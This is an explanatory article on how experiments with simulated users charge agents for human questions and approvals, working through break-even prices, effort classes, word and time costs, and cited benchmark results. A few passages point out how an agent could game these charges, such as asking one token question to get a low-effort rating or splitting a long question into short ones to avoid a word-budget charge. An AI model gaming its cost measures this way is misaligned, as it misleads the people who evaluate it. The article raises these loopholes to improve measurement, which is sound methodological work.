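# How simulated experiments charge for human questions and approvals, and how the charge decides the result

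## What a human-gated experiment compares, and why it needs a price

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a shop's order system or a code editor, and chooses its own steps toward a goal. Developers can run the same agent in two ways. In the *autonomous configuration*, it works alone after the first instruction. In the *gated configuration*, it may, or must, consult a human before it continues. To find out which does better, researchers run both on the same tasks, with the same model and tools. Few can afford to have a real person take part in thousands of runs, so many use a *simulated human*, which is a script or a second language model that answers questions or approves actions.

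The results inform an argument about how to build these systems. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), a position paper, argues that designs with a human in the loop should come before autonomous ones, because people supply missing information, correct the agent's output and take control when the stakes are high. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 plays the human, measures how much graded levels of human participation add to task success, safety and recovery from failure. A company deciding whether to keep a person in the loop could reasonably use numbers like these, but it would learn very little from them if the gated agent won only because the experiment didn't charge for the person's time.

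### One shopping task, run both ways

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapts a set of tasks from WebShop, a mock online store for testing agents. The agent receives a request as vague as "Find me milks & creams." GPT-5.5 plays the shopper and has the details the agent isn't given: dietary requirements, package size and a price cap. The agent can search the store, open product pages, choose options and buy. A program then scores the purchase against the shopper's full list of requirements.

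In the autonomous configuration, the agent has to guess at the list. In the gated one, it can send the shopper a *clarification question*, a request for information it lacks, such as whether the milk must be lactose-free. The shopper answers only what the agent asks.

The other kind of consultation is an *approval*, a human decision to allow or refuse an action that the agent proposes. In the store, an approval rule would require the agent to show the shopper the carton and its price and wait for a yes before paying. The shopping task has no such rule, though the customer-service tasks in the same study include mandatory confirmations. An approval stops a bad purchase if the shopper notices that it is bad, but it doesn't tell the agent what the shopper wants.

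### Why success alone favours the gated agent

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, unlimited asking raised the average shopping score of eight models from about 23 to 39 points out of 100, with an average of 1.28 questions per task. Across the study's four customer-service domains (shopping, plus retail, airline and telecom support), GPT-6 Astra scored 51.5 points without questions and 74.4 with them. These gains are unsurprising because the simulated user has facts on which the score depends and reveals them only when asked, which puts an agent that cannot ask at a disadvantage.

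Decision theory supplies a more general reason. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard treated a piece of information as something with a fair price, namely the amount by which it raises the expected result of the decision it informs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to an agent's questions. Let V be the expected score of the best action on the agent's present beliefs. A question may bring answer y with probability p(y), and after that answer the best action has expected score V(y). Then:

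value of the question = Σ p(y) × V(y) − V

For an agent that reasons correctly, this cannot fall below zero. Whatever the answer, the agent could still take the action it would have taken without asking, and that action is worth V when averaged over the possible answers. Switching to a better action after some answers can only raise the average.

Suppose the agent estimates a 60% chance that the shopper wants lactose-free milk, and everything else is settled. A guess succeeds 60% of the time and a truthful answer makes success certain, so the question is worth 0.4 of a task. If only one carton in the store is under the price cap, the answer would not change the purchase, so the question is worth nothing.

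All of this assumes that the agent asks competently and handles the reply properly, and real agents fall short. Llama-4-Maverick, the weakest model in the study by Zhang and colleagues, went from 17.7 to 20.2 points with unlimited questions, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents a tool for asking a human for help in software and database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task there, about three times as many as GPT 5.3 Codex, and still solved only 9% of those tasks in at least one of three attempts. Other agents ask too rarely. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, agents that could request help seldom did so and gained little. Yet help could make a large difference. When a human could step in unprompted, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate on one tier of tasks rose from 6.7% to 66.7%.

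Most of these results, though, show no gain rather than a loss. Among the exceptions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.49 on the airline tasks with no questions and 0.43 when it could ask one, but the airline set has only 40 test tasks, so the gap may well be noise. Access to a human generally doesn't lower task success when questions carry no charge. On task success alone, then, the ideal gated agent would ask about everything, until the human was in effect doing the job, and that is obvious without an experiment.

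### Net score and the break-even price

A simulated human never tires and never complains. The burden that would limit questions in real use is therefore missing from the raw results, and the experimenter has to put it back by hand. The simplest way is a deduction:

**net score = task score − price × human work**

The *price*, written λ, is the amount of task score deducted for one unit of human work. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the score a user would give up to avoid one unit. The symbol is c when the unit is a single question, as in the experiments by Dong and colleagues.

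Let the gated agent have average task score S₁ and use H₁ units of human work per task, and let the autonomous agent have S₀ and H₀. (H₀ is usually zero, but a shop may require every customer to log in, whichever agent serves them.) The two net scores are equal when S₁ − λH₁ = S₀ − λH₀. Solving for λ gives the *break-even price*:

**λ\* = (S₁ − S₀) / (H₁ − H₀)**

The break-even price, λ\*, is the gain in success from gating divided by the extra human work. The gated agent has the higher net score at prices below λ\*, and the autonomous agent does at prices above it. If gating brings no gain in success, λ\* is zero or negative, so the autonomous agent has the higher net score at any positive price.

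On the shopping tasks, asking 1.28 questions added 16.4 points out of 100, or 0.164 of a full score, so the break-even price is 0.164 / 1.28, or about 0.13 per question. A shopper who would rather lose an eighth of a full score than answer one question is better off with the agent that guesses. The break-even price varies widely by model and task. On telecom support, GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points from 1.6 questions per task, so its break-even price is about 0.20. GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from 5.7 questions, so its break-even price is about 0.01.

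These numbers call for caution because Zhang and colleagues created the agent without questions by blocking the ordinary agent's questions, and did not tune it separately for working alone. A developer who meant to ship an autonomous agent presumably would, and any improvement in how well the agent works alone lowers λ\*.

The formula also shows why a high enough charge always favours autonomy. Task scores run from 0 to 1, so the gain from gating cannot exceed 1. If the gated agent asks two more questions per task than its rival, its break-even price cannot exceed 0.5, even if it solves everything and the rival solves nothing. An experimenter who sets the price above that limit knows the winner before running any tasks. The gated agent can avoid losing only if it responds to the price by not asking, but then it becomes the autonomous agent and can at best tie.

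Dong and colleagues reached this region in a guessing game. Their agent, on Gemini-2.5-Flash, had to identify an animal (worth 1) or diagnose a disease (worth 10) by asking yes-or-no questions. A version that always asked five questions earned 3.65 at a price of 0.05 per question, 0.90 at 0.10 and −4.60 at 0.20. These results lie on a straight line, as the formula predicts, and the line crosses zero, which is what the version that asked nothing earned, at a price of about 0.12. The agents' abilities were the same at every price, but at 0.20 the version that asked nothing did best in the comparison, even though it got almost every case wrong. It beat even Dong and colleagues' own method, which weighs each question against its price and earned −0.96.

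Some papers describe the human's part as small without putting a price on it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tests an agent system of that name on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. The system completed 30.3% of 162 tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had side information about the tasks. The paper says the human helps close the gap to human performance "at a fraction of the cost", but the size of that fraction depends on what an interruption costs. The count of help requests may also miss part of the human's contribution. With a different simulated user, a stronger language model without the side information, the system completed 42.6% of tasks, about 20 more tasks than it completed alone, yet it asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks, or about seven. Either that user contributed in some way that the count leaves out, or a good part of the gain was luck. *ProSoftArena*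 similarly credits "modest human oversight" with large gains in reliability, but it also records the number of interventions and the seconds of human work, so readers can judge whether the oversight was modest.

### Horvitz and the cost of bothering a user

The idea of charging an assistant for its interruptions is much older than language-model agents. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted a calendar entry. It could then do nothing, draft the appointment, or ask first. Each option had one utility (between 0 and 1) if the user wanted the entry and another if not, and the program picked the option with the highest expected utility.

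Invented numbers show how this works. Say that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the entry and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 0.8 in the same two cases, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.6. Asking is a little worse than simply doing the right thing, because it bothers the user, and much better than doing the wrong thing, which is the pattern Horvitz expects to be typical. The expected utilities are:

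- act: p
- do nothing: 0.8 − 0.5p
- ask: 0.6 + 0.3p

Doing nothing is best when p is below 0.25, asking is best from there to about 0.86, and acting without asking is best above that. A question is more of a nuisance when the user is deep in other work. If we subtract 0.1 from both values for asking to reflect this, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between about 0.38 and 0.71. If we subtract 0.23 instead, the range disappears, and the program should never ask, whatever the value of p. A price on questions in an agent experiment has the same effect, except that the experimenter applies it to the final score, whether or not the agent knew about it when it chose to ask.

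LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them with their own or directly set the probabilities at which the program would ask or act. The person being interrupted could therefore decide how heavily to weigh the interruptions. In today's simulated experiments, the simulated user loses no time when interrupted, so whoever designs the experiment has to choose the price. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that λ differs from user to user and that nobody knows it in advance. They therefore report score and human cost separately, along with the break-even price, and use a single value of λ only as an illustration.

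### The 100-task example

A small invented experiment illustrates the choices that follow. A company tests one agent on 100 tasks, each worth 1 if solved and 0 if not.

| | Autonomous | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 100 | 60 | 78 |
| Task score per task | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Clarification questions per task | 0 | 2 |
| Approvals per task | 0 | 3 |

Over the whole test, the gated agent solves 18 more tasks, and the simulated human answers 200 questions and approves or rejects 300 proposed actions. The table doesn't yet contain enough information to pick a winner. The formula takes only one quantity of human work, so someone must first decide how many approvals equal one question in effort. The table also doesn't show how many of the 18 extra successes came from the answers and how many from refusals that stopped a mistake. And it scores a task as 0 whether the agent failed to finish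 it or made a harmful mistake.

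## Choosing which human work to count and how to weight it

Suppose that the shopper in the WebShop tasks is a real person. Besides answering questions and perhaps approving the purchase, she writes the request, checks the milk when it arrives and, if it is the wrong milk, sends it back. An experimenter could charge for any of this work:

- writing the task
- reading and answering clarification questions
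- approving or refusing actions
- reviewing the result
- repairing errors

Zhang and colleagues charge for clarification questions and for any other request that the agent chose to make, and they leave out the rest. Leaving out work doesn't change the break-even price if both configurations need the same amount of it, such as ten minutes spent writing the same request for either agent. Optional questions never cancel, because the autonomous agent asks none, and neither do approvals that only the gated agent has to seek. Review and repair might not cancel either, since an agent that has asked what the shopper wants should buy fewer wrong cartons. Charging only for questions and approvals therefore counts the work that gating adds but not any work it saves.

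### Human time before, during and after the run

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, puts most of this list into a single ratio for each task:

**leverage = human work displaced / (planning time + interruption time + review time)**

All quantities are in hours. The work displaced is the time the person would have needed to do the task herself. Planning time is what she spends specifying the task before the agent starts, interruption time is the total for all the times the agent stops to consult her, and review time is what she spends checking what it produced.

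The denominator of leverage should include all the time the person spends. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. With the gated agent, the person spends 10 minutes writing the request, 9 minutes on three interruptions and 11 minutes on review, which adds up to 30 minutes and a leverage of 4. With the autonomous agent, she spends 10 minutes writing the request and has no interruptions, but review takes 30 minutes because she has to work out what the agent assumed. Her total is 40 minutes and the leverage is 3. If only interruptions were counted, the gated agent would appear to take nine more minutes of her time, when it actually takes ten fewer.

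The ratio rests on an argument that a task needs a certain amount of information from the human, who can choose only when to supply it. If the initial request leaves some out, the human has to supply it during interruptions, or in review if the interruptions don't cover it. The same information can take more effort at one stage than at another. For example, an interruption makes the person switch context, and information that arrives late can mean redoing work. Loosmore therefore gives each stage its own cost factor, but the paper is theoretical and leaves measuring the factors to others.

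If the argument is right, an experiment that gives both agents the same vague request is slightly unfair to the autonomous one. Someone who knew that the agent couldn't ask anything would probably spend more time writing a fuller request. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model remove details from precise task descriptions to make vague ones. When finding which functions in a codebase needed changing, agents trained on vague requests scored 44.1 without interaction and 64.5 with it, on a 0–100 scale that penalises both missed and wrongly named functions. They also trained an agent on the precise requests with no interaction. It would be fairer to compare the gated agent with that one and count the time spent writing the requests.

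The ratio is a poor substitute for the net score. It ranks an agent that saves 10 minutes of work for 1 minute of attention (leverage 10) above one that saves two hours for half an hour (leverage 4), although the second saves the person a net 90 minutes and the first only 9. The numerator is also hard to observe, because nobody did the task by hand. Loosmore suggests either asking a panel to estimate the time or timing people on matched tasks, and warns that panels tend to overestimate when the agent's output looks plausible but is subtly wrong. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the task succeeds. Loosmore lists failure as an open problem and notes that review then becomes another partial round of instructions. In the 100-task example, 40 autonomous runs and 22 gated runs fail, and the experiment is mostly about that difference. The denominator is still a useful checklist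 of the human time to count, if repair is added.

If a task recurs, the person writes the instructions once, so each of N runs accounts for 1/N of the planning time. The same applies to answers. A shopper who says once that she is lactose-intolerant shouldn't have to say it again next week, but an experiment that starts every task afresh counts her answer every time.

### What counts as a question

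Zhang and colleagues count messages, not questions, so an agent that asks about diet, package size and price in one message is charged once. With no limit on asking, their agents sent an average of 2.84 chargeable messages per task, containing 5.39 separate questions as classified by a language model. When the agents could send only one message, the share of messages with several questions rose from 53% to 64%.

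Experimenters can reasonably charge per message, because one message interrupts the shopper once, or per question, because three questions in a message still need three answers. But they cannot apply a charge set for one unit to the other. Unlimited asking raised the average score in the study by 14 points out of 100, or 0.14, so the break-even charge is about 0.049 per message and about 0.026 per separate question. At a charge of 0.04 for "one question", asking is worthwhile if "question" means a message, but not if it means a single thing to answer.

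Zhang and colleagues do not charge for exchanges that a company's own rules require, such as identity checks and the mandatory confirmations in the customer-service tasks, unless the same message also contains an optional request. A language model sorts the exchanges. On 100 cases it agreed with human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other, and every disagreement was about whether to charge.

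The exemption leaves much of the human work uncounted. Agents with no question limit averaged 3.44 exempt requests per task, compared with 2.84 charged ones. On telecom support, GPT-6 Astra sent nearly 12 exempt messages per task in addition to its 1.6 questions. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the same conversations and charged one unit for each exempt request, a one-question limit reduced the user's burden by 38% rather than 73%.

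The exemption is defensible for their purpose, because they compare ways of asking under the same company rules. It would be a mistake in an experiment where the rule is the gate being tested. If the gated agent must get a yes before every payment and the autonomous agent simply pays, exempting the confirmations would hide the human work that gating adds. A workable criterion is to count only the exchanges that would not take place in the autonomous configuration. This includes approvals that exist only because of the gate and leaves out logins, which both configurations need and which therefore don't affect the comparison.

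A question that gets no useful answer should count as human work only if the simulated user sees it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, once an agent has used up its limit, the test software blocks further questions before they reach the simulated user, so these should not be counted. If the agent keeps asking, the software eventually ends its attempt with a message that it can make no further progress, and the task is recorded as a failure.

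Sun and colleagues charge for questions that the user reads but can't answer, reasoning that the user has to think before replying "I don't know" and the agent learns nothing. If an experimenter charged only for answered questions, the agent that asked the worst questions would have the lowest total charge.

### Wrong answers delivered in silence

When an autonomous agent guesses instead of asking and gets it wrong, the human work comes after the task, when the person discovers the mistake. Sun and colleagues try to capture this in their effort rating. They grade a session by its most demanding question, but if the agent asks nothing and gets a vague request wrong, they count the session as high effort because the user must now check and correct the result.

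The rule closes an obvious loophole, but an agent could still improve its rating by asking one token question per task. Suppose two agents both deliver the wrong answer. The first asked nothing, so its session counts as high effort. The second asked one easy question before failing, so its session counts as low effort, even though the user has just as much to fix.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) counts the user's corrections directly. Its agent, REVOIR, weighs the value of an answer against a penalty for asking. In one version of the test, which uses ambiguous factual questions, the user can correct a wrong answer, and each correction counts the same as a clarifying question. This lets REVOIR answer first and leave the user to object. With a small model (Llama-3.1-8B), it used between two and four questions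 and corrections in total. When no correction was possible, it asked between about two and six questions, depending on its settings, and its answers were no better.

Counting a correction as one question seems fair for a factual answer that the user can reject in one line, but it would be far too low a weight for an order already paid for or an email already sent.

### Three verdicts at a price of 0.05

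The 100-task example can use a charge of 0.05 per unit of human work, with each question and each approval counting as one unit. The gated agent uses two questions and three approvals per task.

| Work charged | Gated | Autonomous | Higher net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68 | 0.60 | Gated |
| Questions and approvals | 0.78 − 0.25 = 0.53 | 0.60 | Autonomous |
| Questions, approvals and a repair cost of 1 per failed task | 0.53 − 0.22 = 0.31 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | Gated |

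The agents did the same things in all three rows, and the charge per unit was 0.05 in each. An experimenter could report any one row and truthfully call it the net score at that charge.

The result in the second row depends on counting an approval as a full question. At this charge per unit, the gated agent loses its lead of 0.18 once it uses 3.6 units per task. Its two questions use 2 units, which leaves 1.6 for its three approvals. If an approval takes more than about 53% of the effort of a question, the autonomous agent wins. Glancing at a price and clicking might well take less than that, and carefully reading a code change would take more.

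In the third row, a repair cost of 1 means that cleaning up after a failed task is as bad as answering 20 questions. But the gated agent scores higher than the autonomous one once the repair cost passes about 0.39, roughly the burden of eight questions. Each unit of repair cost lowers the gated agent's score by 0.22 and the autonomous agent's by 0.40, so the gated agent makes up its 0.07 deficit at 0.07 / 0.18.

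The repair charge in the table fits a repair that only restores the earlier state, such as returning the wrong milk and still having none. If the person's repair work also finishes the task, she gets the value of a finished task, which is 1. Crediting that value would exactly offset the repair charge and bring back the second row's figures, 0.53 to 0.60.

Counting review time could also reverse the result in the second row. If the person checks every result and the check takes equally long for both agents, it does not affect the comparison. But the autonomous agent's lead in that row is only 0.07, or 1.4 units of work. If its results take that much longer to check because nobody saw the steps that produced them, the lead disappears.

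### Effort classes

So far every question has counted the same. An *effort weight* is a factor that makes a demanding question count for more than an easy one. The coarsest version sorts questions into a few classes with a fixed charge for each, which is what Sun and colleagues do. Their simulated user, a language model, does the sorting as it answers:

| Class | What the user has to do | Effect on the training reward |
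|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Repeat something already stated in the precise version of the request | +0.05, once, if every question in the session is in this class |
| Medium effort | Think about it, then decline to answer | −0.1 per question |
| High effort | Consult documentation, explore the code or do similar extra work | −0.5 per question |

A completed task adds 1 to the reward, and two high-effort questions cancel that out. A low-effort question subtracts nothing, however many the agent asks. But some of the simulated users prefer few or no questions, and a separate part of the reward penalises an agent that ignores this preference.

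These figures set how much each question changes an agent's score, as well as how questions are weighted against each other. They can decide the 100-task comparison on their own. With approvals and repair again left out, the gated agent scores 0.78 + 0.05 = 0.83 if its two questions per task are both low effort, which beats the autonomous agent's 0.60. It loses if both are medium effort (0.58) or both are high effort (−0.22).

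Clipping rewards can also change which agent wins. During training, Sun and colleagues clip the total reward for each attempt to the range from 0 to 1. With the same clipping in the medium-effort case, a solved task earns 0.8 and a failed one earns 0 instead of −0.2. The average is then 0.78 × 0.8, or about 0.62, and the gated agent now wins. Clipping is a sensible way to keep training stable, but in a comparison of net scores it removes the charge for questions on failed tasks, where the questions didn't help.

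The low-effort class also assumes that the answer to a question already exists in words. This is true of these tasks because the precise request existed first. A real person who writes a vague request often hasn't decided what she wants, and may have to think carefully to answer a question about it.

The charges change how agents behave. Before training, 44% of the model's sessions on the function-finding task were low effort. Training on the full reward raised the figure to 76%, and training without the part that charges for questions lowered it to 38%. Task scores after the two kinds of training were close, at 56.3 and 53.4. Sun and colleagues also report that real users were more satisfied with agents trained in their simulated environment, which supports the training as a whole but is little evidence about whether −0.5 is the right charge for a hard question.

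Their headline score applies a second weighting. It averages task success, low-effort sessions and adherence to user preferences equally, over two kinds of task. Their trained model scores 62.0 and GPT-5 scores 40.4. In task success alone, the two are nearly level on function-finding (56.3 and 55.8) and about four points apart on web research (26.6 and 22.5). Higher task success therefore accounts for less than one point of the 21.6-point lead. The rest comes from the two interaction measures, and the lead would shrink if those measures had half the weight.

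### Costs in words

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid classes by counting words. The user sets two budgets, one for how many words she is willing to read in a message from the agent and one for how many she is willing to write in a reply. Call them B_read and B_write. The cost of a question and its answer is then:

**cost = max(0, words read − B_read) / B_read + max(0, words written − B_write) / B_write**

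The charges for reading and writing are each zero up to a word budget, then rise linearly, reaching 1 at twice the budget. The main comparison sets the budgets at 100 words to read and 50 to write. A 60-word question with a 20-word answer therefore carries no charge. With a 50-word answer, the charge is 0.5 for a 150-word question and 1, the full value of the task, for a 200-word question. The charge has no cap, so it reaches 2 for a 300-word question. Past the budgets, each extra word adds 0.01 if read and 0.02 if written.

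The formula doesn't require a judge, and users can set their own budgets. But the budget applies to each message separately, so even ten short questions incur no charge. An agent could therefore avoid the charge for a long question by splitting it into short ones.

REVOIR uses this charge to decide whether to ask, but when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare it with other agents, they deduct a fixed amount for each question or correction, whatever its length. An agent that split a question into several shorter ones would therefore face a small charge in its own calculation but a large one in the reported results. In a second test, on household tasks such as cooking breakfast to a user's taste, they set a flat charge of 0.0005 per question because the agents used for comparison didn't take charges into account. At that rate, 2,000 questions would offset one perfect score. This setting can test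 whether the agent chooses good questions, but not whether it should ask any.

### Costs in seconds

Time has the advantage that people can measure it. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, did so for a simpler kind of question than agents ask. They train a program to tell positive words from negative ones by asking people about examples. Some questions ask for a label on one word. Others show a list and ask the person to pick the most positive (or most negative) word and label it, or to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. From the response times of crowdsourced participants they fitted an expected time for each type, where n is the number of words in the list:

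- label one word: 4.37 seconds
- pick a word and label it: 4.01 + 0.63n seconds
- rank the list: −0.32 + 4.41n seconds

With four words, picking takes about 6.5 seconds and ranking takes about 17.3. The fitted line for ranking starts below zero, which shows that such formulas hold only for lists about as long as those people actually saw.

These times change which type of question looks best. In simulations built on human ratings of the words, the program needed 1,310 labels to reach 75% accuracy, or 468 picks from lists of four, or 191 rankings of lists of four. Ranking took the fewest questions, but multiplying by the times gives about 95 minutes for labels, 51 for picks and 55 for rankings, so picking was slightly faster. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' program chooses questions by expected information per second, and on this task it cut the learning time by more than 57% compared with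 asking only for labels.

An agent experiment could reuse the method but not the seconds themselves, since there is no reason to expect a question about a database migration to take as long as deciding whether "bad" is a negative word. An experimenter could time a few dozen people on a sample of the agent's real questions and approvals, fit an average for each type, and apply those averages to thousands of simulated runs. The result would be in the same unit as the denominator in Loosmore's ratio, so the time for questions, approvals, review and repair could be added together. The total would leave out irritation, and also the minutes a person needs to get back to what she was doing, unless someone times those too. The wait when she isn't there to answer at once is a separate matter.

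### A cost for attention

Zhang and colleagues start from a count and add two surcharges. For each question q that reaches the user:

**attention cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability**

A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scores both reading effort and avoidability. For reading effort, it considers whether the message makes clear what the agent needs and why, asks for one thing, can be answered without decoding jargon, describes concretely any action the user should take, and is as short as it can be. It then gives an overall readability score r from 0 to 20, and reading effort is 1 − r/20. For avoidability, it rates the question's value v from 0 to 10, and avoidability is 1 − v/10. A question gets a high rating only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. The judge sees the conversation up to the question, but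 not the reply or the outcome, so a sensible question isn't marked down if the answer turns out to be useless.

Say the agent asks, "Does the milk have to be lactose-free?" With r = 16 and v = 8, the cost is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. Now say it sends a rambling paragraph asking the shopper to confirm a price that the agent can read on the product page. With r = 8 and v = 2, the cost is 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 units. Every question costs between 1 and 3 units because Zhang and colleagues give each surcharge a weight of 1. They fixed those weights in advance as a simple default rather than deriving them from data.

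At a charge of 0.05 per unit, these scores determine which agent comes out ahead in the questions-only row of the 100-task example. If both questions resemble the one about lactose, the gated agent loses 0.14 to the charge and scores 0.64, ahead of the autonomous agent's 0.60. If both resemble the rambling paragraph, it loses 0.24 and scores 0.54. The two agents tie at 1.8 units per question.

Part of this effect comes from the scale of the effort weights. Every question counts for at least 1 unit, so the average must be higher, and agents under a question limit in the study averaged about 1.47 units per question. An experimenter who replaces a plain count with these weights and keeps the old price effectively raises the price per question by almost half. Dividing every weight by the average would undo that. It would also show how little the weights can affect a comparison with an autonomous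 agent that asks nothing. That agent is charged nothing for questions under any weights, so only the average weight of the gated agent's questions matters, and changing that average is equivalent to changing the price. Weights matter more when two gated agents are compared and one asks better questions than the other.

The scores also depend on the judge. On held-out pairs of questions, GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators about which question was more worth asking 90% of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Grok-4.6, given the same instructions, agreed with them 77% of the time. The choice of judge affected one of Zhang and colleagues' findings, about an agent that checks each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers before sending it. On a sample of questions scored by both judges, the agent's questions were 3.5 points more valuable (out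 of 100) by GPT-5.6-Sol's ratings but only 0.7 points by Grok's, which was not distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.6-Sol also favoured the readability of questions from OpenAI models slightly more than the annotators did, which matters to anyone using the charge to rank models from different companies.

### Do people feel the cost?

The surcharge for avoidability needs a justification, because a pointless question already lowers the net score by adding a unit of attention cost without improving task success. Charging extra makes sense only if people find pointless questions more tiring than useful ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues showed two professional annotators 120 pairs of conversations, with the same task and model within each pair. In 60 pairs, the conversations had different numbers of questions. In the other 60, they had the same number of questions and similar lengths, but their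 attention costs differed by at least 0.5 units. Without knowing the costs, models or outcomes, the annotators said which conversation was more tiring overall, and then which had the more burdensome questions.

The table gives the share of answers, leaving out ties, that picked the conversation with the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pairs and score used | More tiring overall | More burdensome questions |
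|---|---|---|
| Different number of questions, attention cost | 62.5% | 90.8% |
| Same number, attention cost | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| Same number, question value alone | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| Same number, reading effort alone | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Same number, words in the questions | 56.7% | 49.6% |

The 75% for overall tiredness is the most informative figure, although with 60 pairs its margin of error runs from about 65% to 85%. The tiredness question didn't mention how frequent, readable or justified the questions were, which are the factors that make up the cost. Annotators judging the burden of the questions were told to consider all three, so some of the agreement in the right-hand column was built in.

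Ranking the pairs by question value alone does almost as well as ranking them by the full cost, so the evidence supports charging extra for questions that the agent had no need to ask. The evidence is much less informative about reading effort, because the paired conversations typically differed by only 0.10 units in reading effort, against 0.70 in question value, and the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The weak result for word count is mildly discouraging for a cost based on words, like the one in REVOIR, but that test was also limited, because the pairs were of similar length by design.

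The annotators were also reading someone else's conversation, so they didn't have to find an order number or interrupt other work to reply. Someone reading a transcript may notice that a question was pointless more easily than that it took a lot of work to answer.

Even if the cost ranked conversations perfectly, the ranking wouldn't determine how much to charge. An annotator who finds a 2.4-unit question more tiring than a 1.4-unit question would give the same answer if the true burdens were 10 and 1, or 1.1 and 1. Multiplying every cost by ten also leaves the ranking unchanged, but it reduces the break-even price to a tenth. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe their tests as concerning rankings, not the weights.

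No one asked the annotators how much task success they would give up for a less tiring conversation, which is the tradeoff λ represents. An experimenter could offer people a choice between two shopping agents, one that buys the right milk 60% of the time without asking anything and one that buys it 78% of the time after asking two questions. Varying these numbers until people have no preference would measure the tradeoff in the right units, at least for this task.

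## Charging a flat price for each question

The most common way to charge for questions is to deduct the same amount, c, for each one, without weighting it by effort. The experimenter can subtract c from the score for each question after the run, in which case the agent need not know about it. The experimenter can also use c as a threshold in the agent's decision rule, so that the agent asks only if it expects the answer to be worth more than c.

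In the 100-task example, with a price of 0.05 per question and approvals left out, charging only in the score lowers the gated agent's result from 0.78 to 0.68. If the company also tells the agent the price, the agent might drop the less useful of its two questions per task and solve 75 tasks instead of 78. Its net score would then be 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, which is slightly higher even though it solves fewer tasks. The price used in the score and the price given to the agent can differ, so a published result should state both.

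### ReHAC's price per human step

An early language-model case comes from Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*. In their method, ReHAC, a small trained model decides before each step of a task whether ChatGPT or the human should take it. The reward is:

**R = T − λC**

T is the task score, from 0 to 1, and C is the number of steps the human takes. Each step is part of the job itself and probably takes more effort than answering a question.

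Feng and colleagues use the same λ to train the model and to score it. They tried 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, then kept 0.08 for two more datasets. They call λ a hyperparameter, a setting the experimenter picks, and give no reason for any of the values.

The table gives their results at λ = 0.08, in points out of 100, with GPT-4 playing the human.

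| | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | InterCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT takes every step | 22.4 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Human takes every step, task score | 54.8 | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| Human takes every step, net score | 23.9 | 43.4 | 33.7 |
| ReHAC, task score | 46.9 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| ReHAC, net score | 31.4 | 61.1 | 60.1 |

The human scores higher than ChatGPT on all three datasets before the charge, but after it she leads only on HotpotQA, by 1.5 points. The deduction on HotpotQA is 31 points, or about 3.9 steps at 8 points each. At λ = 0.10 the deduction would be about 39 points, and the human would score 16 to ChatGPT's 22. Their order therefore changes within the range of prices that Feng and colleagues tried.

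ReHAC has the highest net score in every column, but the comparison slightly favored it. ReHAC was trained with the same λ used in the scoring, whereas one of the baselines, ChatGPT prompted to choose who should take the next step, was told that human help is costly but not given λ. On HotpotQA, the prompted ChatGPT's net score was 29.3, only about two points below ReHAC's.

### Asking only when the answer is worth more than the price

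Dong and colleagues built the price into the agent without any training. Their rule compares c with the value of a question, as defined earlier, and works like this:

1. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It computes the expected utility of each action it could take now. The best of these is V.
3. For each candidate question, it estimates the probability p(y) of each answer y, revises its beliefs as if it had heard that answer, and finds the expected utility V(y) of the best action then.
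4. It subtracts V and c from the average of V(y). If the result is positive for at least one question, it asks the question with the highest result and starts again with the reply. Otherwise it acts.

A language model supplies all the probabilities. To keep the set of answers small, the agent asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

Suppose the shopping agent has narrowed the choice to two cartons of milk and estimates a 30% chance that the shopper needs lactose-free. The lactose-free carton costs more, so buying it earns only part of the score if she doesn't need it.

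| | Needs lactose-free (30%) | Doesn't (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the lactose-free carton | 1 | 0.6 |
| Buy the ordinary carton | 0 | 1 |

If the agent doesn't ask, the lactose-free carton is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 and the ordinary one is worth 0.70. The agent would buy the lactose-free carton, so V is 0.72.

The agent can settle the choice by asking, "Does the milk have to be lactose-free?" Whatever the shopper replies, the agent can then buy a carton worth 1. Without asking, it would expect 0.72, so the question is worth 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

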